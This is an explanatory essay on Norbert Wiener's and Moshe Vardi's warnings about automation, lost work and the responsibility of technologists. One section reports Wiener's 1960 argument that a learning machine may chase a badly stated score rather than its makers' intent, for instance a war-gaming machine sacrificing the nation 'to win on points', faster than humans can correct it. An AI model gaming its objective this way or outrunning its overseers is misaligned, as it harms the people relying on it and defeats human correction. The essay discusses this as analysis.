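# Moshe Vardi and Norbert Wiener on the human use of technology

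## What did Norbert Wiener warn about automation?

Moshe Vardi is a computer scientist at Rice University and a former editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. For more than a decade he has warned that automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines, harms workers. He also believes the people who build technology are responsible for its effects.

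Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician, gave similar warnings from the late 1940s. He earned his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of aiming anti-aircraft guns, and that work led to a new science, cybernetics. He concluded that machines would soon take over routine judgment as well as heavy labor, and that mass unemployment could follow. He made this case most famously in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers.

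### Cybernetics and the automatic factory

Cybernetics, which Wiener named from the Greek word for steersman, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses the results of what it has done to adjust what it does next. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when it measures that a room is colder than the setting, and turns it off when it measures that the room has warmed up. Time's *In Man's Image*, an article on Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*, compares the thermostat to a man who finds the room too cold and puts more coal in the stove.

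Engineers had used feedback since at least the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. By the 1940s, electronics had extended what they could do with it. A vacuum tube allows a faint electrical signal to control something as heavy as a steel-rolling mill, so engineers could build the decision-making part out of small, cheap circuits and amplify its output. With a fast computer as the decision-making part, a feedback loop like the thermostat's could run a factory. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, used the automobile assembly line as his example. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and gauges would turn the state of the work into numbers. The computer would compare the numbers with instructions on a tape, then drive the motors, valves and tools, and the gauges would send back the result.

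Wiener did not think cost would prevent factories from automating. The largest computers of the day cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much of that money went into design, since nearly every machine was a new model. A smaller computer, good enough to control a factory, might cost a few thousand dollars in moderate-scale production. Wiener had told Vannevar Bush, a pioneer of computing machines, as early as 1940 that the automatic factory was coming.

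### The economic argument

Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950 and revised it in 1954. Chapter IX of the revision contains his full economic argument, which starts from the first industrial revolution, when engines replaced muscle. Wiener wrote that a laborer with a pick and shovel could now do little more than clean up after a bulldozer, and that a man with only physical strength to sell had nothing worth anyone's money. He predicted that in a second industrial revolution, machines would replace routine human judgment as well.

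This is why he expected offices to suffer along with workshops. The new machines would reach all work that called for "judgments of a low level". A factory's cost accounts draw on figures that the production line already generates, so a computer can keep the books. Low-paid clerks could transfer incoming letters to punched cards, and a machine could do most of the remaining work. While discussing statistical quality control, Wiener offered a rough test. A computer can follow any procedure so standardized that a clerk can follow it without understanding the logic. He exempted the corner grocery and garage, because a small business could not afford the capital cost and varied work would need a new program for almost every job. The size of the fields and the changeable weather also gave farm laborers some protection.

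The rest of Wiener's argument depends on his claim that an automatic machine, whatever feelings it may or may not have, is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". The machine works without wages, so anyone who does the same work for a living is competing with slave labor and must accept its economic conditions. Wiener had already made this argument in *Cybernetics*, in a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. There he picked out "competition" as the key word. Mechanical slaves do not involve the cruelty of human slavery and may well be good for humanity, but making people compete with them for work does harm.

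Strictly, this shows only that wages will fall. A worker who accepts slave terms still has a job, but the 1954 chapter moves quickly from poor terms to mass unemployment. Wiener supplied the missing step in a 1949 essay, which the journalist John Markoff excerpted in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (2013). He wrote that the value of a routine factory worker could sink until he was "not worth hiring at any price". If a machine does the job for less than a person needs to live on, no pay cut will save the job. The worker may still be able to find another. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an online essay, gives the usual objection from economists that when a product takes less labor to make, some of the workers move to making other things, and everyone ends up with more. Wiener did not answer this objection in the chapter. His case is strongest when machines arrive faster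 than workers can move to other jobs.

Wiener expected rapid change, with unemployment that would make the Depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke" and might ruin even the industries that had bought the machines. He did not trust employers to hold back. He wrote that owners in lumber and mining had taken the profit and left the public to clean up, and that nothing in industrial tradition kept a manufacturer from making quick money and getting out before the crash. He guessed that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, though he admitted that the timing was an economic question on which he was no expert. He thought a major war could shorten this to under five years by drawing workers into the army.

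All these passages appear in the 1954 text. Language Log's *AI panics* dates several of them to 1950 but quotes the 1954 wording. The ideas are certainly older than the revision. In a letter of August 1949, Wiener made the slave-labor argument, described the threat to judgment, gave the ten-to-twenty-year estimate, and said that his forthcoming book would bring these ideas to a head. On August 18, 1950, the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* (reproduced by Afflictor) reported his prediction that Moscow and the new mechanical brains might together push the United States into a "decade or more of ruin and despair".

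### Human and inhuman use

The title comes from a protest Wiener made in the 1950 edition, which Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to a 1989 reprint. Wiener described organizations in which orders only come down from above, an ideal he ascribed to fascists and to strong men in business and government. He wrote that he wished to devote the book to a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings". In cybernetic terms, a person in such an organization is an output device. He carries out instructions, and nothing he notices or learns goes back up to change them.

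A human use would draw on abilities that valves lack. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the philosopher Terrell Bynum traces this idea to Wiener's view of biology, in which an ant's rigid body limits what it can learn, while a human being is physically equipped for learning and may spend half a lifetime at it. Variety and possibility are inherent in the human organism. The principles of justice that Wiener lists in the 1954 edition include the freedom of each person to develop the full measure of the possibilities in him.

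Wiener thought the loss of repetitive factory work need not be a misfortune, and he never proposed that society should keep such work for its own sake. In the 1954 chapter he hoped that the end of deadly dull tasks could give people the leisure for "full cultural development", though he added sourly that they might get more radio and movies instead. The steam engine had clearly helped when it took over the pumping of mines, work that slaves had done in the silver mines of New Spain. But the textile mills had made life worse for spinners and weavers who were already badly off. Wiener partly blamed the technology, because early steam engines were cheaper to run on a large scale and could transmit power only through shafts and belts, so owners crowded many looms into one building. He thought much of the spinning and weaving could have stayed at home if small electric motors had existed from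 the start. He also wrote that the new machines had created new responsibilities before any code existed to deal with them. For him, a machine's effect on people therefore depended on its design and the rules around it as much as on mechanization itself. In *Cybernetics* he had gone further and called for a society based on values other than buying and selling, which would take planning and struggle.

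The 1954 revision toned some of this down. The first edition ended with an attack on American business and military leaders, whom Wiener accused of borrowing the Communist Party's methods without sharing its beliefs. Heims finds that attack largely missing from the second edition, which Wiener organized around the physics of chance and disorder. Heims misses the earlier bluntness, and suggests that a publisher in the McCarthy years would have preferred to avoid the subject of capitalists misusing technology. The revision also gives the chapter on industry a new, more hopeful ending. Wiener reports there that he had since attended two large meetings with business managers, that many of them saw the social dangers, and that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as in 1950.

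### Machines that do what they are told

Wiener feared other effects of automation besides unemployment. In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, invited him to describe what the ultimate machine age would be like. Markel disliked the first draft and asked for another. The paper then asked for the first draft back so it could combine the two, but Wiener was travelling in Mexico and gave up on the project. The essay stayed in his papers at MIT until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, came across it in December 2012. The *Times* printed excerpts in May 2013, almost 64 years after Wiener wrote it. The MIT archive now has an eight-page copy under the title *The Machine Age* (1949).

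Much of the essay covers the same ground as the book, in harsher words. Wiener wrote that if industry combined the new machines with its present way of valuing people, the result would be an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". Near the end, he warned of a different danger, that machines will do what people ask of them even when people should have asked for something else. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money on a magic charm and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener added that a machine that learns is even harder to direct, because the more independence people give it, the more it may act against their wishes.

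Wiener developed this warning more fully ten years later, in a December 1959 lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science that *Science* printed in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in, using a checkers program as evidence. The simplest such program gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces won or lost and their freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and uses them in later play. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the list of features but not the strategy, which he could not fully predict.

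Wiener argued that a machine may pursue the purpose people gave it instead of the one they had in mind. He imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. It would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well sacrifice the nation to win on points. This could happen without any malfunction, because the scoring rule described the goal badly, and the flaw would matter more as the machine played better.

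Wiener also warned that human criticism of a machine may come too late. He granted that people could probably come to understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. A driver who sees a wall only as the car reaches it cannot stop in time, even with working brakes. Wiener compared the problem with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but the patient falls over because he can no longer sense the position of his body. Similarly, an off switch does not help an operator who does not know when to press it. In Wiener's example from industry, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles, having learned too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

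Wiener's warning depends on both claims. People can correct a badly stated purpose if they find the error in time, and a machine too fast to supervise does little harm if its purpose is right. He therefore advised anyone starting a process too fast to interrupt to be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener saw a moral puzzle here too, and he returned to slavery to explain it. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, but these aims conflict. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have ended up running the affairs of less intelligent Roman masters. In the book, he had described the slave as a rival who undercuts the free worker, but in the 1960 paper he focused on the master, who may lose control of what he owns.

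### What Wiener did about it

Wiener acted on his views before he published most of them. A research scientist at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper for a guided missile project. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no scientist could assume that giving out information was always innocent. He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He said he would publish nothing further that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He admitted that his refusal was a gesture, because the company could get the paper from the government with enough effort.

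Wiener turned this gesture into a policy and refused Defense Department money for the rest of his career, which hurt him because that money paid for much of the research in his own field. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement*, which draws on the historian Ronald Kline, describes how American cybernetics became based in two military-funded laboratories while Wiener, its founder, took little part. MIT chose Jerome Wiesner to lead its own research unit. According to Heims, most of Wiener's scientific colleagues thought him an eccentric at best on such matters, though Albert Einstein considered his attitude to the military exemplary.

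On August 13, 1949, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, a letter now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. A leading industrial corporation had just asked him whether it should go into automatic control mechanisms. He knew what technical advice he would give and that it would lead to a factory without employees, so he refused unconditionally. But he told Reuther that his silence alone would achieve little, since the ideas were "very much in the air" and someone else would soon offer the same advice. He proposed that the unions act first by taking part in producing the machines and securing the profits for an organization that served labor. If Reuther preferred to suppress the ideas, Wiener would support that too, and he asked for no payment in either case. If the union was not interested, he would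 have to look for an industrial group with a liberal and honest labor policy, but he said he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough.

Wiener mentioned in the letter that he had approached the labor movement before, without success. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes a later paper, according to which he could not convince union officials of how serious the problem was, and his contacts never produced the joint planning he wanted. Accounts differ on how hard he tried. Bynum describes him meeting union leaders, managers and policy makers to discuss new rules and laws, while a commenter on the online essay could find only a few letters to two or three officials.

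Managers were more receptive to Wiener. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes a Manhattan dinner where the Society for the Advancement of Management honored him and he warned his hosts that automatic factories might come too quickly. Such invitations help explain the hopeful ending he wrote in 1954, but his hope was that managers would act well, and he did not withdraw his forecast. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

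## Where does Vardi draw on Wiener, and how do their forecasts about work compare?

Vardi took up automation and jobs almost half a century after Wiener's death, and he does not cite Wiener in the columns, articles and interviews where he makes his case most fully. The only documented link is an award named after Wiener, which Vardi received in 2021. Their arguments are similar enough to compare, but they differ most over mass unemployment. Wiener confidently predicted it, while Vardi came to stress it less than the loss of middle-skill jobs.

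### Whom Vardi cites

Vardi wrote about the subject for a general audience in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2012. In the opening, printed in Nextgov's *The consequences of machine intelligence* (2012), he traces the idea of an explosion in machine intelligence to the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. He then turns to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and to Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who wrote in 2000 that new technologies threatened to make humans an endangered species. On work, he cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined that by 2030 most people would work only 15 hours a week. Chopra (2012) quotes that passage.

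Vardi's later pieces also rely on people other than Wiener. In *The Future of Work*, a *Communications of the ACM* blog post, he cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. In *Humans, machines, and the future of work* (2016), which began as a talk in Oxford in December 2015, he cites Alan Turing. In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, he takes his account of jobs from the economist David Autor. Wiener's name does not appear in the abstract of Vardi's 2017 talk *Humans, Machines, and Work*, or in the titles and summaries of his recent *Communications of the ACM* columns, which range from click-through contracts to social media.

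Two of Vardi's phrases sound like Wiener's. One, "the most effective use of mankind", is close to the title of Wiener's book. Vardi took it from a letter that Ada Lovelace, known for her work on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, wrote to Babbage in 1843. He credits her in a 2016 column in *Communications of the ACM* and in a podcast, *Moshe Vardi (Part 1) on social implications of technology*.

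The other is the title of his Vienna Gödel Lecture of May 27, 2021, which Vitt (2021) announced for TU Wien in *Technology Is Driving the Future, But Who Is Steering?*. The title could allude to Wiener, who named cybernetics after the steersman. In the abstract, however, Vardi connects his theme with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the city between the wars, and with digital humanism. This movement was launched in Vienna in 2019 to promote digital technology shaped by human values and needs.

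Wiener would have been a useful precedent for Vardi. In *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, an interview in *Communications of the ACM*, Vardi repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question about what happens if AI research succeeds. He finds it amazing that very few people have asked this, and he faults Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence for ignoring the implications. Wiener asked much the same question in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, also published in 1950, although he was thinking of machines that exercise routine judgment and Vardi of machines with general intelligence.

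The Society on the Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), part of the engineering organization IEEE, gave Vardi the award, whose full name is the Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility. He was its 22nd recipient, according to IEEE SSIT's *Dr. Moshe Vardi Awarded SSIT Norbert Weiner [sic] Award* (2021). The society honored him "for leadership in raising awareness on adverse societal consequences of computing and communication technologies". Its president, Clint Andrews, presented the award online on July 22, 2021, at an IEEE conference on Wiener.

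Andrews compared the two men in Rice University's *Vardi wins award for social and professional responsibility*, remarking that Vardi "exemplifies Wiener's unrelenting engagement with the social consequences of new technology". IEEE.tv lists Vardi as a speaker in the video of the conference's opening, but neither the society nor Rice quotes an acceptance speech. The similarities between their forecasts therefore come from comparing the two, and Vardi has not credited them to Wiener.

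### From Watson to 2045

Vardi's concern about AI began in 2011, when IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz that tests knowledge of history and popular culture. People had expected a computer to win at chess for many years before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Watson's win was a surprise, Vardi recalls in an interview, Vardi and Steffen (2025), *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi*. He began to think that AI might be closer than people assumed, and the more he considered the consequences, the more he worried. He says he has since been "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed.

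In *A World Without Work*, an interview with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Vardi noted that his research had collected close to 37,000 citations in about 37 years, while an article he wrote on this issue got 50,000 hits in three months.

In *The Future of Work*, Vardi predicted that by 2045 machines would be able to do "much of the work that humans can do". The February 2016 report *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* makes the stronger claim that machines could do almost any human job within 30 years. It also raises the question of whether the global economy could adapt to unemployment above 50 percent. Vardi's forecast was about what machines would be able to do, and the unemployment figure was only part of a question. Employers will not necessarily replace a person with a machine that can do the same job, because the machine must also be cheaper. Wiener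 had considered this for factories by estimating what a control computer would cost.

Vardi also expected machines to do work that Wiener's test left out. Wiener had asked whether a clerk could follow a procedure without understanding its logic. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and some economists concluded that machines could not take over skills that nobody can fully describe. In 2004 economists gave this as a reason that driving was unlikely to be automated soon. A year later a Stanford vehicle drove itself more than 100 miles along a desert trail.

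In his 2016 column, Vardi argued that machine learning offers a way around Polanyi's barrier. His evidence was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It had developed something like intuition by playing many games against itself, so nobody had to write that skill down. Wiener knew about learning machines, but he treated them mainly as a problem of control, and his forecasts about jobs depended mostly on procedures that people could write down.

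Vardi's test case was automated driving, and he expected engineers to solve its technical problems within the coming decade. Close to 10 percent of US jobs involved operating a vehicle, and he thought most of these would disappear. He still wanted driverless cars, because car accidents killed about 1.25 million people a year and human error caused more than 90 percent of the accidents.

### Is a life of leisure a good one?

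Vardi doubts the common reply that everyone can enjoy more leisure if machines do the work. In *The Future of Work* he imagines a few rich people and a great many poor ones who live on government subsidies, much as the Roman masses had free bread and circuses. He would object even if society solved this economic problem, because he believes that "work is essential to human well-being".

Vardi supports this with stories. Before the expulsion from Eden, he writes, Adam and Eve had plenty of food without work and were no better than apes. Afterwards they had to work for a living, and people mastered fire and invented agriculture. His 2016 article adds a play by Theodor Herzl, *Solon in Lydia* (1904), in which a man named Eukosmos discovers how to make flour without growing wheat. Most people no longer need to work, which is disastrous for society, and Eukosmos drinks poison so that his method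 will die with him.

Wiener was more hopeful about free time, and saw the end of repetitive jobs as a possible gain. Vardi values work itself, but his stories are not evidence about how people live without it. He comes closer to evidence in the 2016 column, where he cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who found that mortality was rising among white middle-aged Americans because of suicide and substance abuse. Vardi suggests that losing jobs to automation may explain this rise. But people who lose their jobs usually lose income and standing too, so the finding cannot show that a comfortable life without work would harm them.

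### The shrinking middle

Over time, Vardi focused more on what machines had already done. In the abstract of his 2017 talk, he wrote that technology had been hurting working Americans for 40 years and that people should stop discussing the subject as if it were far in the future.

Vardi presents much of his data in the 2016 article. From 1953 to the early 1980s, US labor productivity, economic output, employment and income all rose together, for so long that people came to regard the link as an economic law. After that, productivity and output kept growing while private employment and median household income flattened. In the 2016 column, Vardi noted a similar pattern in manufacturing, where output had reached an all-time high but employment had peaked around 1980 and fallen below its 1947 level.

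In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, Vardi cites a 2014 paper in which the MIT economist David Autor provided evidence that information technology was destroying routine office and manufacturing jobs while creating new high-skill jobs. Economists call the result labor polarization, in which high-skill and low-skill jobs grow while middle-skill jobs shrink. This pattern appears in Autor's data for the United States and 16 European Union countries, so a purely American cause is unlikely.

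Polarization can do harm without raising unemployment. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software and takes one in a warehouse still counts as employed, but she may earn much less. Vardi's later case therefore does not depend on a collapse in the number of jobs. In the *Communications* interview, he describes computing professionals as the winners of the change and working-class Americans as people who have lost ground for a generation.

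It is harder to say how much of this machines caused. Vardi argues that the turn to free trade and deregulation that began around 1980 created competition that pushed manufacturers to automate. A reader commenting on his 2016 article asked about the decline of trade unions. Vardi answers the suspicion that the jobs had simply gone to countries such as China by saying that manufacturing employment had fallen there too, though more recently. That weakens the simplest offshoring explanation, but it does not separate the effects of machines from those of trade and policy.

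### The economists' objection

Vardi quotes the economist Kenneth Rogoff for the usual objection. Since the start of the industrial age, people have feared that machines would cause mass unemployment. Neoclassical economists predicted that workers would find other jobs, perhaps after a long adjustment, and Rogoff thinks they have mostly been right.

Vardi replies that the new machines are different because their builders want them to outdo people at almost everything. If the builders succeed, machines can take the new jobs too. He also cites a study that found only 0.5 percent of the US labor force in 2010 working in industries that had not existed in 2000, and notes that Facebook had fewer than 13,000 employees. To explain why past recoveries may be a poor guide, he imagines two horses talking in the early twentieth century. One worries about cars and the other trusts that new jobs for horses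 will appear, but employment for horses peaked in 1915.

The 0.5 percent figure is not a direct answer to Rogoff, since displaced workers can also find jobs in old industries. A machinist who becomes a hospital orderly has moved to an industry that existed long before 2000. The horse comparison depends on Vardi's premise about what machines will be able to do. Horses were used mostly for their muscle power and had little else to offer once engines were better. People are in the same position only if machines come to do nearly everything people can do for pay, either better or more cheaply.

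Both sides allow for a long adjustment, and its length matters to the people living through it. Vardi estimates that societies took at least 200 years to adapt fully to the industrial revolution, because they lacked the modern welfare state until after the Second World War. He doubts they can adapt to intelligent machines in a few decades. Wiener had the same worry about automatic factories arriving too quickly.

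The debate in 2026 follows similar lines. Virk (2026), in *Will AI Take All Of Our Jobs*, calls mass unemployment a myth with a kernel of truth, since AI will eliminate some jobs but also change others and create new kinds of work. Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, is a podcast with Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech. The distinction between tasks and jobs matters because most jobs combine many tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker may spend more time on the rest, or the employer may need fewer workers.

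The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a related argument to AI researchers in Seoul in July. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) writes that no milestone companies reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that the jobs of the future will be radically different and people will have to adapt a great deal. Arguments like these count against a sudden collapse in employment, but they count less against polarization, which developed over decades without such a collapse.

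### How the forecasts have held up

Wiener was wrong about the slump. His estimate of ten to twenty years put it in the 1960s or early 1970s, when, according to Vardi's own data, employment and income rose along with productivity. The worst recession since the 1930s came more than half a century after Wiener's book. In the 2012 essay, Vardi called productivity growth from technology "at least a major factor" in the job losses of those years but did not present it as the only cause.

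Wiener did better at predicting which work was at risk. Language Log quotes his statement that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". Autor's evidence on routine office jobs, from some sixty years later, fits that statement. The growth of low-skill jobs fits Wiener's exception for small garages and groceries better than it fits his view that physical strength is not worth selling.

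Wiener's argument about wages has also held up better than his forecast of unemployment. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) on whether Wiener had reason to worry reports that service jobs had largely replaced the lost manufacturing jobs in the United States, but usually at lower pay. Wiener's comparison with slave labor had implied that workers would face worse terms of this kind. The article adds that some factories had moved to Mexico and Southeast Asia for cheap labor, regardless of smart machines, so automation accounts for only part of the change.

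It is too early to judge Vardi's forecast for 2045, but his forecast about driving has reached its deadline, and he has admitted he got the order of events wrong.

### Vardi in October 2026

In a Hebrew interview on October 4, 2026, Vardi told Avi Blizovsky of the Israeli science site Hayadan that he had once expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last (Blizovsky, 2026). Self-driving cars have advanced more slowly than he expected, while young researchers in mathematics and theory already ask what place they will have when AI helps with their research. He does not claim that all these occupations will disappear. When doctoral students ask him for advice, he tells them to be flexible and agile.

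This reversal is a problem for how both men ranked jobs by risk. By Wiener's test, mathematical research should have been safe for a long time, because no clerk could do it by following instructions. Vardi had seen that machine learning could handle tasks that can't be reduced to instructions, but he expected it to affect driving first.

Vardi expects AI to have a much larger effect than the internet, though he fears that investment has run ahead of revenue and that a bubble could burst and do serious economic damage. He sees no contradiction between these views and cites Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The internet went on to change commerce and daily life after the dot-com bubble burst.

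Vardi is much less sure what those effects will be. Wiener had given a rough date for the new machines while admitting he was no expert on the economics. Vardi, who says he is no expert on business, offers no detailed forecast of life in ten years' time. He thinks the hardest thing to predict is how people will respond, and he told Blizovsky that robots are simple and people are complicated. He believes science fiction writers have sometimes imagined the social consequences of intelligent machines better than computer scientists have. He cites Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because in them simple rules for robots run into a complicated human world.

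## If the harms were foreseen, are technologists responsible for them?

Wiener described the automatic factory and its dangers before most of the technology existed, and engineers then spent decades automating routine factory and office work. This history suggests an argument for holding technologists responsible:

1. By 1950, Wiener had publicly predicted that automation would harm workers.
2. People who build a technology after such a warning cannot plead ignorance of the harm.
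3. They therefore share responsibility for the results.

Vardi often states the conclusion, but the full argument is a reconstruction. He does not appeal to Wiener or to 1950. He comes closest to the point about ignorance in a January 2024 column, *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!*, which Slashdot quotes. He writes that one can see "the forewarnings" in his own past columns, and that all computing professionals should accept responsibility for computing's current state.

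Vardi usually gives other reasons. In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, he argues that computing professionals are responsible for the technology because they created it and it has become so powerful. In an interview with Barbara Steffen (Vardi and Steffen), he says that the fundamental principle of ethics for technology should be that technologists think about the consequences in advance. This standard is stricter than the reconstructed argument, under which an engineer who never heard a warning could plead ignorance, because it faults that engineer for not considering the possible harms.

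"Responsible" can also mean either that people deserve blame for harm already done or that they have a duty to do something about it. The title of the 2024 column suggests blame, but most of Vardi's proposals concern the duty. The duty is easier to defend than the blame because it does not depend on what anyone knew in 1950.

### What the field knew

In a 2023 interview with *Communications of the ACM*, Vardi complained that very few people have asked what happens if AI succeeds, and that Turing's 1950 paper ignored the implications. If so few people asked, most of those who built computers probably heard no warning from their colleagues, which makes it harder to claim that technologists had been warned.

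Wiener's book of the same year shows that one pioneer did ask. He wrote for general readers and the press took an interest in him, but most of his scientific colleagues thought him eccentric on such matters. His warning was available, but the field had not absorbed it. An engineer who automated a payroll office in the 1960s might truthfully have said that nobody had told him clerks would suffer, but he could have found out.

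Some technologists may have preferred not to know about the harms, which is a weaker excuse than having no way to learn about them. Vardi recalls that after one of his talks on automation and labor, someone told him not to give talks like that because they would be bad for funding. One remark from a person he cannot identify is weak evidence about a whole field, but it shows a motive for keeping quiet.

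Vardi describes his own career as a case of late discovery rather than foresight. He compares himself with Ender, the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, who wins battles he believes are simulated and then learns that he has destroyed a real planet. Vardi started programming at 16 because it was fun, and he writes that he realized only recently that computing is not a game. Ender is a poor example of someone who ignored a warning, because he did not know the battles were real.

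### Which harms could anyone have predicted?

Vardi's list of harms is much longer than Wiener's. Wiener predicted that routine workers in factories and offices would lose jobs or pay, which covers part of what economists now call labor polarization. He did not describe smartphone addiction or the spread of fake news through social media. Vardi cites a 2017 paper in *Clinical Psychological Science* that attributes the recent rise in teen depression and suicide to the smartphone. In the interview with Steffen, he goes further and calls smartphones combined with social media "the only credible explanation" for the rising suicide rate among children. That argument depends on how well he has ruled out other causes. Even if he is right, the engineers of 1950 had no warning of this harm.

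Wiener's warning about badly stated purposes applies to some of the later harms. Vardi describes social media companies using AI to moderate content with the main goal of maximizing user engagement, and a system can achieve that goal while leaving its users worse off. But the warning applies to almost any machine with a goal, so an early Facebook engineer could not have used it to predict which features would hurt which users.

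Both men admit that prediction is hard. Vardi told Steffen that two years before their interview he would not have guessed that ChatGPT would come so soon. He also said that when the COVID pandemic began, he told people a vaccine would take five years, but it took one. He doubts that scientists and engineers are the best people to foresee long-term consequences, and says he would choose the writers of the television series *Black Mirror* instead. Wiener wrote in 1960 that looking ahead is "difficult, exacting, and only limitedly achievable" for an individual scientist. He still thought scientists must try, and must keep re-examining their belief that their work serves human ends.

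That re-examination answers part of the objection, because builders who cannot predict an effect can still look for it after release. Vardi says one of computing's failures is that it does not assess what happens when people use a technology on a large scale. For years Facebook's slogan was "frictionless sharing", and few people asked what would happen when two and a half billion users could share things easily. He worries that by the time anyone notices the effects, the damage has often happened and regulation has become very difficult. He therefore wants companies to slow down and any agency that regulates AI to include lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts.

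Vardi takes the Amish as a partial model. When a new technology arrives, a council of elders asks what it will do to the close communities the Amish want to live in. Cars carry people too far away, so the Amish do without them. They accept cellphones, which let people talk to each other, but not smartphones or social media. The elders can decide this because their community shares values and accepts their rulings. Vardi is not sure computing could do the same, but he thinks technologists can at least stop and ask about a technology's impact.

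### From regulation to personal ethics

Vardi has changed his mind about how much to ask of individuals. In 2018 the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had collected data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent and used it for political purposes. Newspapers declared an ethics crisis in computing, and universities hurried to launch ethics courses. In January 2019 Vardi wrote in *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* that the problem was a crisis of public policy rather than ethics.

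Vardi's example was the Ford Model T, which went into production in 1908. Car crashes now kill more than a million people a year, but the fatality rate has fallen for over a century, thanks to safer cars and roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws rather than ethics training for drivers. He applied the same reasoning to surveillance capitalism, the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's name for business models that profit from collecting and using personal data. He thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give up models that were very profitable and legal in many countries. If society found them offensive, he argued, it should pass laws against them, as it bans the trade in human organs.

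The car example also shows that a foreseen harm does not by itself make it wrong to build something. A carmaker can predict that some drivers will crash, but few people would conclude that nobody should make cars. The size of the benefits also matters, as does whether builders and lawmakers can reduce the harm. Vardi reasons this way about driverless cars. He wanted them for the lives they would save, although he expected them to put drivers out of work. Foresight does support a duty to prepare, for example by helping the drivers before their jobs disappear.

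The technology industry had long resisted regulation by arguing that it stifles innovation. Vardi replied that the whole point of regulation is to chill certain kinds of innovation, and that it also encourages others, as car regulations did for safety and fuel efficiency. He admitted that clumsy rules can do unpredictable damage. Wiener had met the same resistance, and wrote that the "whole propaganda" of industrialists was that government should leave a new industrial potential to whoever wished to invest in it.

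Later in 2019, Vardi attended the Vienna workshop that launched digital humanism. He described it in *To Serve Humanity*, a column in *Communications of the ACM* named after a 1950 science fiction story in which aliens promise to serve mankind and their handbook turns out to be a cookbook. In the column, he compares computing with other fields whose scientists discovered that their work could do harm. The German chemist Otto Hahn felt ashamed after seeing chemical weapons at the front in the First World War. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, later opposed the fusion bomb. Biologists acted at an earlier stage. In 1975, about 140 biologists, lawyers and physicians met at Asilomar in California and drew up voluntary safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources.

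Asilomar is Vardi's best example of foresight leading to action. The participants knew enough about the possible hazards to agree on precautions without needing a precise forecast.

The workshop led to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), which lists Vardi among its authors. The manifesto refers to a "joint responsibility for the current situation and the future" and calls on practitioners everywhere to accept a share of it and to understand that no technology is neutral. It also calls for effective regulation and intervention against technology monopolies, so it treats personal responsibility and law as compatible.

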